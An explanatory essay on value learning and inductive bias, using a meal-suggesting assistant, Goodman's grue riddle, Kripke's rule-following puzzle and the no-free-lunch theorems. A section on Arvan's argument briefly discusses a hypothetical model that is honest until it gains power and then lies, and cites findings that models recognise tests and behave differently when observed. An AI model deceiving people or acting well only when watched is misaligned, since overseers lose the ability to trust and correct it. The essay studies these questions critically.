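# Which assumptions a value learner needs, and how to tell them from harmful prejudice

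## What is a value learner, and what is an inductive bias?

A value learner is a person or system that infers what someone values from evidence such as choices, ratings or statements. Examples include a grandmother working out which dishes a visiting child likes and a film service that bases its recommendations on viewing history. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined value learners as agents that can learn and pursue goals they do not know at the start, provided that their designers tell them what counts as evidence about those goals. This condition matters because a list of someone's choices doesn't include a rule for interpreting them, so the learner has to supply one.

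People became interested in such systems because goals are hard to write down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares specifying goals with recognising cats in video, where writing a rule by hand is hopeless or nearly so but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. A trained system can still learn the wrong rule, which Soares illustrates with an old parable about a program meant to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were all taken on a cloudy day and those without them on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. That rule fitted the training photographs as well as the intended one did, but it failed on new photographs.

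### An assistant for Ana

Suppose a phone app suggests meals to a woman named Ana. The meals differ only in whether they contain meat, whether they are spicy and whether they are served hot, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. The app has a record of five of them.

| Meal | Meat | Spicy | Hot | Did Ana eat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable curry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lentil soup | no | no | yes | yes |
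| Cold chilli noodles | no | yes | no | yes |
| Beef stew | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cold spiced chicken | yes | yes | no | no |

Three kinds are missing: hot spicy meals with meat (a lamb curry), cold mild meals with meat (a ham sandwich) and cold mild meals without meat (a green salad). The assistant keeps a separate note about cake, because Ana has said she wants to avoid it but still sometimes eats it.

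The assistant is trying to learn Ana's reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is by her values. For example, the stars a diner would give every dish on a menu, including dishes the diner never orders, make up a reward function. In the simplest version of Ana's case, the number is 1 for a kind of meal she wants and 0 for a kind she does not.

A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. In the driving example from Ge's lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function describes how desirable it is to be in a given position on the road, while the policy prescribes what to do with the car there. Ana's policy would list what she eats in every circumstance, including cake on some evenings. That policy alone doesn't show whether her reward function gives cake a high number.

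The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses that a learner can consider, and it can't learn anything outside that set. Ana may want or not want each of the eight kinds of meal, independently of the others, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible reward functions. An assistant that can consider all of them can represent any taste she might have. A narrower assistant might consider only the six rules about a single feature, such as "Ana wants whatever is spicy" or "Ana wants whatever has no meat". Only the no-meat rule fits the record, so the narrow assistant predicts that Ana will refuse the lamb curry. The record covers only five of the eight kinds of meal, so eight of the broad assistant's reward functions still fit, and in four of those she wants the lamb curry.

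Shrinking the space is one way to reach a prediction. Another is a prior, which gives probabilities to the hypotheses before the learner sees the data. A doctor in Oslo who hears in January that a patient has a fever thinks of flu before malaria, without ruling malaria out. Bayes' rule says how to combine a prior with evidence:

P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

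The last term is the prior. Suppose the broad assistant treats the record as free of error and starts out thinking the no-meat rule is nine times as probable as each of the other seven rules that fit. After the five meals, it gives the no-meat rule a probability of 9/16 and puts the chance that Ana refuses the lamb curry at 12/16, or 75%. With equal priors, the same five meals would put that chance at 50%.

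Both the restricted space and the lopsided prior are forms of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data equally well. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, call a restriction of the space an absolute bias and a preference within it a relative bias. Relative bias seems to matter more in today's large neural networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, observes that such a network's inductive biases depend more on soft constraints within its hypothesis space than on the hard limits of that space.

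Animals have inductive biases too. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) contrasts experiments on rats and pigeons. Rats that feel sick after eating an unfamiliar food avoid it afterwards, but if an electric shock follows the food instead, they never learn to avoid it, however often the pairing is repeated. Rats are biased towards the hypothesis that food causes nausea over the hypothesis that food causes shocks. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons had no such bias. A machine fed them at regular intervals whatever they did, and each bird came to repeat whatever it had happened to be doing when food first arrived, such as pecking or turning its head.

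The rats' bias helps them because bad food causes sickness in their world. In a laboratory where food caused shocks, the same bias would keep them from learning the connection. The term "inductive bias" is therefore neutral. Ana's assistant couldn't do better by having no inductive bias, since the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can generalise beyond its data without one.

### Choices, comparisons and statements

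Evidence about what people value usually comes in one of three forms, and a value learner needs different assumptions to infer a reward function from each.

Observed behaviour is the oldest source. Inferring a reward function from it is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and produces a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for observed behaviour that is optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it more loosely, as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A learner that assumes Ana's behaviour is optimal must treat everything she eats as the best choice by her own values, so it concludes that she values cake and that what she said about avoiding it was mistaken or insincere.

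Behaviour also means little until the learner knows what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and point out that nobody specifies this set for ordinary behaviour. The learner has to guess it, and may guess wrong. If lentil soup was the only food left in the canteen, Ana's eating it is weak evidence that she likes it.

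Pairwise comparisons remove that guess. The learner shows a person two options and asks which is better, a method common in preference learning. But each answer carries less information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small navigation task in which a person compares two paths for a robot, one across a rug and one around it. If the person prefers the path around the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function on which crossing the rug is good. It learns nothing about the value of reaching the goal, because both paths reach it. Similarly, if Ana prefers the soup to a ham sandwich, the assistant learns how she ranks them but not whether she would be glad of either.

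People leave things out when they say what they want, even though statements look like the most direct evidence and can in principle be as precise as the speaker likes. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. A language model predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices alone and 71% from the written instructions alone. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data, so people had trouble putting into words preferences that language could express.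 The gap between the participants' choices and their instructions was small, though, and the instructions worked better for a quarter of them.

A person's ratings can also differ from what they say they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity in AI answers, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other users perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on the textual measures designed to capture it. Concrete requests matched ratings better. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated. Ana's "I want to avoid cake" is fairly concrete by this standard, but it doesn't specify whether she means tonight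 or for good, or whether she would make an exception for a birthday.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Inductive bias is only one meaning of "bias." *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) sorts the AI literature on bias into 18 topics and two broad conceptions, one technical and one social, and finds no framework that unites them. In *Why we need biased AI*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2022) distinguish unfair bias in machines, inductive bias and human cognitive bias. Waters and Honenberger (2024) note in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that this list omits plain systematic error. A value learner can have that kind of bias too.

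Systematic error is what statisticians mean by bias. Imagine that the assistant could learn about Ana many times over, each time from a fresh record of the same length, and that someone averaged its predictions. Its statistical bias for a meal *x* is the gap between that average and the truth:

Bias(*x*) = average prediction for *x* − true value for *x*

Variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their average from one record to the next, and the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. An inductive bias is part of the learner before any data arrive, whereas a statistical bias depends on what the truth is. If Ana decides by meat alone, the narrow assistant has a very strong inductive bias and hardly any statistical bias. Dietterich and Kong show the trade-off between statistical bias and variance on an artificial sorting problem. A learner with a weak inductive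 bias, which copies the label of the most similar past example, made 2,074 errors on average, of which only 377 were systematic. A learner that had to keep its rules short made 4,476, of which 4,281 were systematic, because its strong preference for short rules was wrong for that problem.

A cognitive bias, in the sense used here, is a regular departure from rational choice by the person being observed, which makes their behaviour a misleading guide to their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The paper's test case is similar to Ana's. A simulated person goes out for lunch three times, ending up twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which they reach by a long detour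 that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise concludes that the person prefers donuts. The paper's model allows for temptation, so a reward counts for more when it is close than when it is far away, and it puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of seven points either way. That is close to an even split, so the result is better evidence against inferring values from the most frequent choice than it is evidence of what this person wanted.

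In everyday use, "bias" means social prejudice. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way people consider unfair. The legal sense is older and does not mention groups. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) quotes its definition as judgement based on preconceived notions rather than an impartial look at the facts.

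One assumption, such as a guess about someone's culture based on their name, can be a bias in several of these senses at once. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that language models presume a cultural background from a user's name in the prompt and adapt their answers to it. This can assign people to the wrong culture or oversimplify their own. A name can reach a chatbot without the user thinking about it, for instance through a memory feature. Explicit mentions of a user's identity skew the answers more than subtler signals do, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026).

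Suppose Ana's assistant assumes she is Mexican because of her name and raises the probability that she wants spicy food. This is an inductive bias, since the five meals fit equally well whether or not she would eat the lamb curry, and the assistant uses her name to favor one possibility. If she would in fact refuse it, the assumption also produces statistical bias, because the assistant will tend to err in the same direction whichever meals it learns from, as long as lamb curry is not among them. The assumption also looks like social prejudice, because it judges Ana by a group she may not even belong to. Cognitive bias is also involved if the assistant believes that Mexicans cannot resist sweets. It would then attribute Ana's choice of cake to weakness, but conclude that another user who made the same choice simply likes cake.

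None of this yet settles whether the guess from Ana's name is wrong to make. Waters and Honenberger define a bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry, such as treating two groups alike. By that definition, a bias may be good or bad depending on the standard and the context. The no-meat rule also goes beyond Ana's record, and the assistant needs some assumption like it to judge whether she would want a lamb curry. We therefore have to ask which assumptions the assistant needs to learn Ana's wants from a few meals and a remark about cake, and which would be prejudices about her.

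## Can a finite record of choices show which values a person holds?

All five meals in Ana's record fit the rule that she wants whatever has no meat. They also fit other rules that agree with this one on every meal so far but disagree with it on later meals. Observing more meals never rules out all of these alternatives. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the colour of emeralds.

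### Goodman's emeralds

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined was green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, writes out the usual inference as a thousand premises, from "Emerald 1 is green" to "Emerald 1000 is green", followed by the conclusion that all emeralds are green. The argument seems good because each premise is an instance of the conclusion. Goodman then invented two words. Their definitions, which Norton (2003) quotes in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, depend on some future time *t*:

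- A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

Let *t* be 1 January 2030. An emerald that stays underground until after *t* is grue if it was always blue, so grue things don't have to change colour. Every emerald in the sample is green and was examined before *t*, so every one is also grue. All thousand premises stay true if we replace "green" with "grue", but the conclusion now implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue. Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help, because a world where all emeralds are grue is uniform in that respect.

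An obvious objection is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our words in terms of theirs:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is grue.

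In that language, "green" is the word with a date in its definition. A ban on words defined using dates would therefore exclude "green" for the grue speaker, just as it excludes "grue" for us.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepted this. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), he asked why we treat some conjectures as legitimate and reject others that the data support equally well. He called the predicates in legitimate conjectures "projectible". His riddle is a case of underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares it with Descartes' demon, who could give us all the experiences we now have even if there were no rocks or trees.

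### The same riddle about Ana

We can do the same with meals. Call a meal "veaty" if Ana gets it before 1 January 2030 and it has no meat, or if she gets it later and it has meat. Call all other meals "megetarian". The three meals Ana ate had no meat, and they were also veaty. The two she refused had meat and were megetarian. Two hypotheses therefore fit her record perfectly:

- Ana wants whatever has no meat.
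- Ana wants whatever is veaty.

The two hypotheses make the same predictions about every meal until the end of 2029 and different predictions about every meal after that. The mention of a date isn't a reason to dismiss the second hypothesis, since someone who starts with "veaty" and "megetarian" needs a date to define "vegetarian".

This version differs from Goodman's because Ana's wants would have to change on New Year's Day, while no emerald changes colour. A closer parallel is the hypothesis that Ana wants vegetarian food in the kitchens the assistant has seen so far and meat in all others, which could be true without any change in Ana. It is also more believable, since she may well eat differently elsewhere if she shares every kitchen in the record with a vegetarian partner.

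The assistant with 256 possible reward functions could not represent these hypotheses, because it described meals only by meat, spice and temperature. Adding whether a meal comes before or after the start of 2030 gives 16 kinds of meal and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 reward functions. Ana's record settles five of these kinds, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 reward functions fit it. In half of those, Ana will not want lentil soup in 2030. Leaving out the date was therefore an inductive bias, and a sensible one, but nothing in Ana's record supports it.

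AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a variant in which grue is an ordinary colour. He imagines a planet with several green suns that are always in the sky and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up. The inhabitants find "grue" a useful word for such stones, which we would call white, and they can recognise some of them by their hardness without knowing the time. On Earth, we can learn an object's colour and the time independently. Armstrong concludes that green is a natural category relative to our surroundings, and warns that a powerful AI could alter those surroundings until a different category became the easy one to learn.

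People's surroundings vary much more than emeralds' do. "Vegetarian at home" is a useful category for understanding someone with a vegetarian partner, but it may be useless for someone who lives alone.

### Do the answers for colours work for values?

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A predicate is more entrenched the more people have used it in past predictions, and when two hypotheses conflict, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicate. People have made predictions about green things for thousands of years and about grue things almost never. This fits Goodman's wider view that rules of inference and accepted practice justify each other.

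Entrenchment carries over to values fairly well. It favours "vegetarian" over "veaty", and it can also handle values that include dates, as many real ones do. Someone who gives up meat for Lent wants vegetarian food until Easter, and a pregnant woman may avoid raw fish until the birth. "Until Easter" is an entrenched phrase, so an assistant that followed Goodman would take it more seriously than "until 1 January 2030". But a community's habits entrench a predicate, whatever the individual person is like. "Mexican" and "spicy" are as entrenched as "vegetarian", so Goodman's rule gives the assistant no reason to distrust a guess about Ana's tastes based on her name.

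Other philosophers look for the difference in the properties themselves. Norton reports that W. V. Quine held that green is a natural kind in our broader science and grue is not. Quine also suggested that natural selection could explain why our sense of similarity works, since creatures that grouped things badly would have left fewer descendants. David Lewis applied the idea to interpreting people. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth quotes the line that charity leads an interpreter to impute "a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue". Lewis extended this to desires. On his view, we should suppose that someone wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

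Lewis's example is convincing, but the natural categories of science are often the wrong ones for values. A person who keeps kosher may eat beef and drink milk, but not together, and no science of food would single out that combination. An assistant could instead use the categories that matter to people, but it would then need to know a good deal about human values before it started learning Ana's. A grandmother has that knowledge because she is human and has raised children. A machine has to get it some other way.

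Norton thinks that the symmetry between green and grue defeats what was new in Goodman's riddle. If the symmetry is perfect, so that every statement in our whole science has a counterpart in terms of grue, then we probably have two descriptions of the same facts, just as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres describe the same length. So an account of induction shouldn't choose between them. Anyone who insists that the two descriptions differ must appeal to a difference that neither can express.

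In ordinary life the symmetry between green and grue is imperfect, so some fact distinguishes them, and we can use it. Norton points out that gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but no similar generalisation holds for properties like grue. We know this about gems through further inductions in chemistry and gemology. How to justify those inductions is Hume's problem, which Norton treats separately.

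The same reasoning applies to Ana. If she gave up meat because of how farms treat animals, that reason will be just as good on New Year's Day in 2030, and the veaty hypothesis doesn't explain why her diet would change. But the assistant has to infer her reason from what she says and does, and that reason is itself partly a fact about her values. Generalisations about people's diets are also less reliable than those about gems. Emeralds of one type nearly always have the same colour, while plenty of people go back to eating meat.

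### A Bayesian reason to doubt grue

A Bayesian would say that the difference between green and grue lies in the prior. Both hypotheses predict exactly the emeralds we have seen, so the evidence cannot change the ratio between them:

P(all green | evidence) / P(all grue | evidence) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

If the hypothesis that all emeralds are green is more probable after we have seen a thousand emeralds, it was already more probable before we saw any. The philosopher Branden Fitelson worried that a low prior for grue might just be a prejudice expressed in Bayesian terms. Neth tries to justify the low prior with two assumptions. The first is random sampling, meaning the emeralds are equally likely to turn up in any order. The second is that green is observation-independent, meaning that knowing which emeralds are green doesn't help us predict when we will see them.

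Together, these assumptions imply that all orders of a given number of green and blue emeralds are equally probable. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Suppose we are going to see *n* emeralds and "all grue" means that the first *k* are green and the rest blue. That is one order out of many, so we get an upper limit:

P(all grue) ≤ 1 / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of *n*. If only the first five of ten emeralds are green, the limit is 1/252. If only the first five of fifty are green, it is 1/2,118,760. "All green" has no such limit, because it allows only one order of colours.

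Neth also gives an example with four emeralds, in which the number of green ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. "All green" then has a prior of 1/5. Two green and two blue also has a prior of 1/5, but this is split equally among six possible orders, so "two green, then two blue" has a prior of 1/30. After the first two emeralds turn out to be green, Bayes' rule triples both probabilities, to 3/5 and 1/10, so "all green" is still six times as probable.

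A defender of grue could instead assume exchangeability for grue and bleen, and argue that "all green" is improbable. Neth replies that random sampling doesn't justify it. Under this assumption, we would have to consider two green emeralds exactly as probable as two blue ones, even if we had good reason to expect blue.

The argument works well for emeralds, but both of its assumptions are doubtful for Ana. Suppose she chooses between a vegetarian dish and a meat dish at twenty dinners, and picks the vegetarian dish at the first ten and the meat dish at the last ten, as she would if she gave up a vegetarian diet halfway through. Under exchangeability, the prior probability of this sequence could be no higher than 1/184,756. If the assistant also considered every total number of vegetarian choices equally probable, it would put the chance of a vegetarian choice at the next dinner at 50%, even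 though she had just eaten meat ten times in a row.

Watching Ana can also change what she does, whereas observing an emerald doesn't change its color. She may choose differently because she knows the app keeps a record, or she may come to like what it suggests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the second effect "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions alter the preferences by which people will later judge it.

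A low prior for the veaty hypothesis is still reasonable, because people tend to change their diets gradually or after events such as an illness or a move, and seldom on a date that has no meaning for them. A preference for simple hypotheses might be another reason. But the knowledge about diets comes from other people's lives, so the assistant has to assume that it applies to Ana when interpreting her record.

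### What makes a rule Ana's rule?

Saul Kripke found a related puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's writing on rules. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) explain it in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All your earlier sums fit both operations.

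Goodman's riddle is about what the evidence lets us predict, while Kripke's is about what makes a particular rule the one you follow. His sceptic would ask this even of someone who knew everything you had ever done or thought. Suppose Ana has always said that she doesn't eat meat, and a friend offers her chicken grown from cells in a tank, which she has never considered. It may be that no fact about her so far settles whether her rule forbids it, in which case a longer record wouldn't help the assistant.

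One reply is that Ana's rule consists in her dispositions, meaning what she would do in each situation. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic can repeat the question by asking how you know that you have a disposition to add and not one to "quadd". Kripke also objected that we are disposed to make mistakes, and Ana's evenings with cake may be an example.

Kripke's answer is that a community's practice of correcting its members determines what counts as following a rule. That suits arithmetic better than personal values. Other vegetarians can tell Ana whether they count the chicken as meat, but they can't tell her whether she wants it. She may have to decide, and the assistant would do better to ask her than to search her past meals. Barman and colleagues note a similar limit in testing language models. People hold a human speaker to a rule through an ongoing practice, but a test checks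 a model only against a fixed record of judgements about particular cases.

### Does the riddle make AI alignment impossible?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that these puzzles make it impossible to align language models reliably with human values. In a paper in *AI & Society*, he claims that the models are so complex that researchers must work out what they have learned mostly by observing their outputs and internal activity. He describes what a model has learned as a function, meaning a rule that determines what the model does with each input. For every "aligned" function that fits the observations, he argues, infinitely many "misaligned" ones fit them too, because they differ from it only at some later time or in some new situation. Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably infer which function a model has learned, and that misalignment is always far more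 probable than alignment.

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. He says that the two are "equally consistent with all the same data" before that date, and that no research could therefore show in time which one a model had learned. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but the example works just as well with a later one.

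Arvan is right that the two functions are consistent with the same data, and the data support them equally in the sense of raising their probabilities equally. But his conclusion depends on the functions being equally probable given the data. That is true only if they were equally probable beforehand, and neither Goodman's riddle nor Kripke's gives any reason to think they were.

The infinite number of misaligned functions doesn't determine their probability either. Suppose we assign a probability of 99.9% to permanent honesty, 0.05% to a switch to lying on the first possible date, 0.025% to a switch on the second, and so on, halving each time. The infinitely many dishonest functions then have a total probability of 0.1%. The 99.9% is arbitrary, and someone more pessimistic could choose 5%, but we can't tell who is right by counting the functions.

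Evidence about language models is more useful, and some of it supports Arvan's worry. Arvan says that models can recognise tests and give the responses they expect to satisfy the experimenters. If so, their behaviour depends on whether they are observed, and Neth's reason for doubting grue doesn't apply to them. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew that someone was observing them. In another study he cites, models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The hypothesis that a model behaves well only when watched should therefore be taken more seriously than the hypothesis that emeralds are grue.

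Neural networks can also fail outside their training range without any strategy. When Barman and colleagues tested models on addition, accuracy was close to perfect for numbers of the lengths used in training but collapsed for longer ones. They examined six methods from the literature for reducing the problem. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. Results like this are good reasons to test a model well beyond its training data, but they don't show that every model is misaligned.

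Arvan also argues that studying a model's internal workings cannot settle the question, because those observations are finite too. But finite evidence can still favour one hypothesis. A model that will lie once it gains power must have some way of detecting that it has gained power, and researchers can look for that mechanism. This follows Norton's approach of finding a fact that breaks the symmetry. If they don't find the mechanism, that is evidence against the hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to detect the mechanism if it existed.

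If the argument were sound, we would have no grounds to trust people either. A bank clerk who has been honest for twenty years might be following the rule "be honest until 1 June", which fits the whole record. Arvan recommends that we control AI as we control human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But relying on deterrence means expecting that what deterred people or machines before will do so again. "Punishment deters them" and "punishment deters them until 1 June" fit the same records, so his argument, if sound, would also defeat his proposal.

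One could answer that we know much more about people than about language models, because we share their biology and have long experience with them. That is a fair reason to trust the clerk more than a chatbot, but anyone who gives it accepts that background knowledge can make one hypothesis more probable than another when both fit the record.

Großmann defends a milder conclusion, that nobody can reliably guarantee that an AI system will stay aligned across open-ended use, although developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Goodman's riddle supports the first part, because a guarantee would have to rule out every hypothesis that fits the record but departs from its pattern later. Ana's assistant can't guarantee that she will want lentil soup in 2030, but it can have good reason to expect it, provided that its assumptions about how people's tastes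 change are roughly true.

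## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about learning values?

Goodman's riddle shows that Ana's record fits rival rules about what she wants. The no-free-lunch theorems describe how well a learner does on average across all these rules. On this average, a learner that beats chance on some problems does worse than chance on others.

The argument behind the theorems predates them. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, considered a learner that can represent every possible rule and rejects a rule only if it conflicts with the data. Such a learner has no inductive bias, and it can't classify any case it hasn't seen. Ana's assistant is in this position if it starts with all 256 reward functions and no preference among them. Eight of them fit the five meals in the record, and these eight differ only on the three kinds of meal missing from it.

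| Rule | Wants lamb curry? | Wants ham sandwich? | Wants green salad? | Mistakes if the assistant predicts by the no-meat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 7 (no meat) | no | no | yes | 0 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 1 |

Ana wants each missing meal under four of the rules and doesn't want it under the other four, so counting the rules for and against a meal would always give a tie. If the assistant saw her eat a lamb curry, only rules 1 to 4 would remain, and they would still split evenly on the ham sandwich and on the salad.

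*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are *n* kinds of case, *k* possible values for each and *m* observed cases, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those give any particular value to any particular unseen case. For Ana, these numbers are 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4. If her reward function gave each kind of meal from one to five stars, 125 functions would fit, 25 for each possible rating of the lamb curry.

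### Wolpert's theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert turned this kind of count into a theorem about learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out a simple version of it, which uses the following terms:

- *X* is a finite set of cases, such as the eight kinds of meal.
- A target function *f* gives every case its true label, 0 or 1. *F* is the set of all such functions, so Ana's *F* has 256 members.
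- *S* is a training sample that contains some of the cases, but not all, with their true labels.
- A learning algorithm *A* takes *S* and produces a prediction *A*(*S*) for every case.
- *L*(*A*(*S*), *f*) is the share of the unseen cases that *A*(*S*) gets wrong when *f* is the truth.

The theorem holds for every algorithm *A* and every choice of training cases that leaves at least one case out:

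(1/|*F*|) × Σ *L*(*A*(*S*), *f*) = 1/2, where the sum runs over every *f* in *F*

The table contains most of the proof. Across the eight rules, an assistant that predicts by the no-meat rule makes 8 × 3 = 24 predictions and gets 12 wrong, so it is right half the time. An assistant that predicts the opposite about each missing meal also gets 12 wrong, as does any other assistant, because each of its three predictions is wrong under exactly four rules. The remaining 248 target functions disagree with Ana's record. They form 31 more groups of eight, one for each other record that the same five meals could have produced. The same count works in every group, so the average accuracy over all 256 functions is also 50%.

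Wolpert's original theorem also covers noisy labels, as when Ana accepts a dish one day and refuses it another. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, drew a consequence for cross-validation, a standard method of choosing between algorithms that trains each one on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. He compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, each method has the lower expected error on as many targets as the other.

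The result applies only to unseen cases, and only when every mistake counts the same. If Ana's tastes are fixed, an assistant that remembers the five observed meals and guesses the other three gets 6.5 of the eight kinds right on average, while one that ignores the record gets four. Wolpert found that if the penalty grows with the square of the error, some algorithms do better than others even without assumptions. For example, a cautious prediction of three stars out of five avoids the largest penalties because it can never be more than two stars off.

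People often confuse this theorem with one that Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 about optimisation, the search for the option with the highest score. A cook who serves Ana one new dish after another to find her favourite is optimising, and can learn any dish's score by serving it. Ana's assistant has to predict her verdict on dishes that nobody has served her. The 1997 theorem compares the performance of search methods averaged over all possible scoring functions, so it is the wrong one to cite for a claim about prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) nevertheless cites it for the claim that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average.

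### Is a uniform average reasonable?

Giving all 256 target functions equal weight amounts to assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin settled Ana's taste for each kind of meal. If that were so, even a thousand refusals of different meat dishes would be no evidence about the next one, so all learners would do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early response to Wolpert that described such a world as one "in which learning is impossible".

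Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption misguided. They argue that if every raven we have seen was black, we don't really think the next is as likely to be white or red as black. They also report the standard objection that we believe the world is orderly because it has been orderly so far, which is itself an inductive inference.

Wolpert accepted that real problems are not spread evenly over all targets, and that some algorithms do better in practice as a result. He was asking what we can prove without assumptions. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he concluded that anyone who fits a rule to data and trusts it on new cases is relying on an assumption about the physical universe. This modest claim seems correct. In his 1996 paper he goes further, arguing that the uniform average has a special status because as many priors favour one algorithm as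 favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem recurs with priors, since this argument gives them all equal weight. Wolpert hasn't justified treating the world as random, though his critics can't prove that it is orderly.

There is also evidence that real data are not random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) measures order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program. If 1,000 yes-or-no choices were made by coin toss, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the record could produce it would be at most 1 in 524,288. The paper uses trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and for most datasets the labels shrink by far more than would be likely by chance.

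They also found that this order is similar across very different subjects. They rearranged tables about airline delays and advertisement clicks into pictures and gave them to image-recognition networks, which still favoured the correct labels over random ones. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so did language models whose weights were still random.

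These experiments are good evidence that the uniform average doesn't describe the problems people give to machines. Tastes are probably orderly too, since "no meat" is a much shorter description of someone's diet than a list of verdicts on every dish. But the assistant can know that a short rule exists without knowing which one it is. Rule 8 in the table, that Ana wants meals without meat that are spicy or hot, is also short, and it agrees with the no-meat rule on all eight kinds except the green salad.

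Ebtekar and colleagues accept Goldblum's findings but ask what the complexity is relative to. A description is short or long only in a particular language, and any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. For example, "veaty" is a single word for someone who grew up with it. They add that the past success of simple rules can't be the ultimate justification for expecting them to keep succeeding, because the same counting argument applies to a learner that tries to learn its bias from earlier problems.

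### Limits that don't depend on an average

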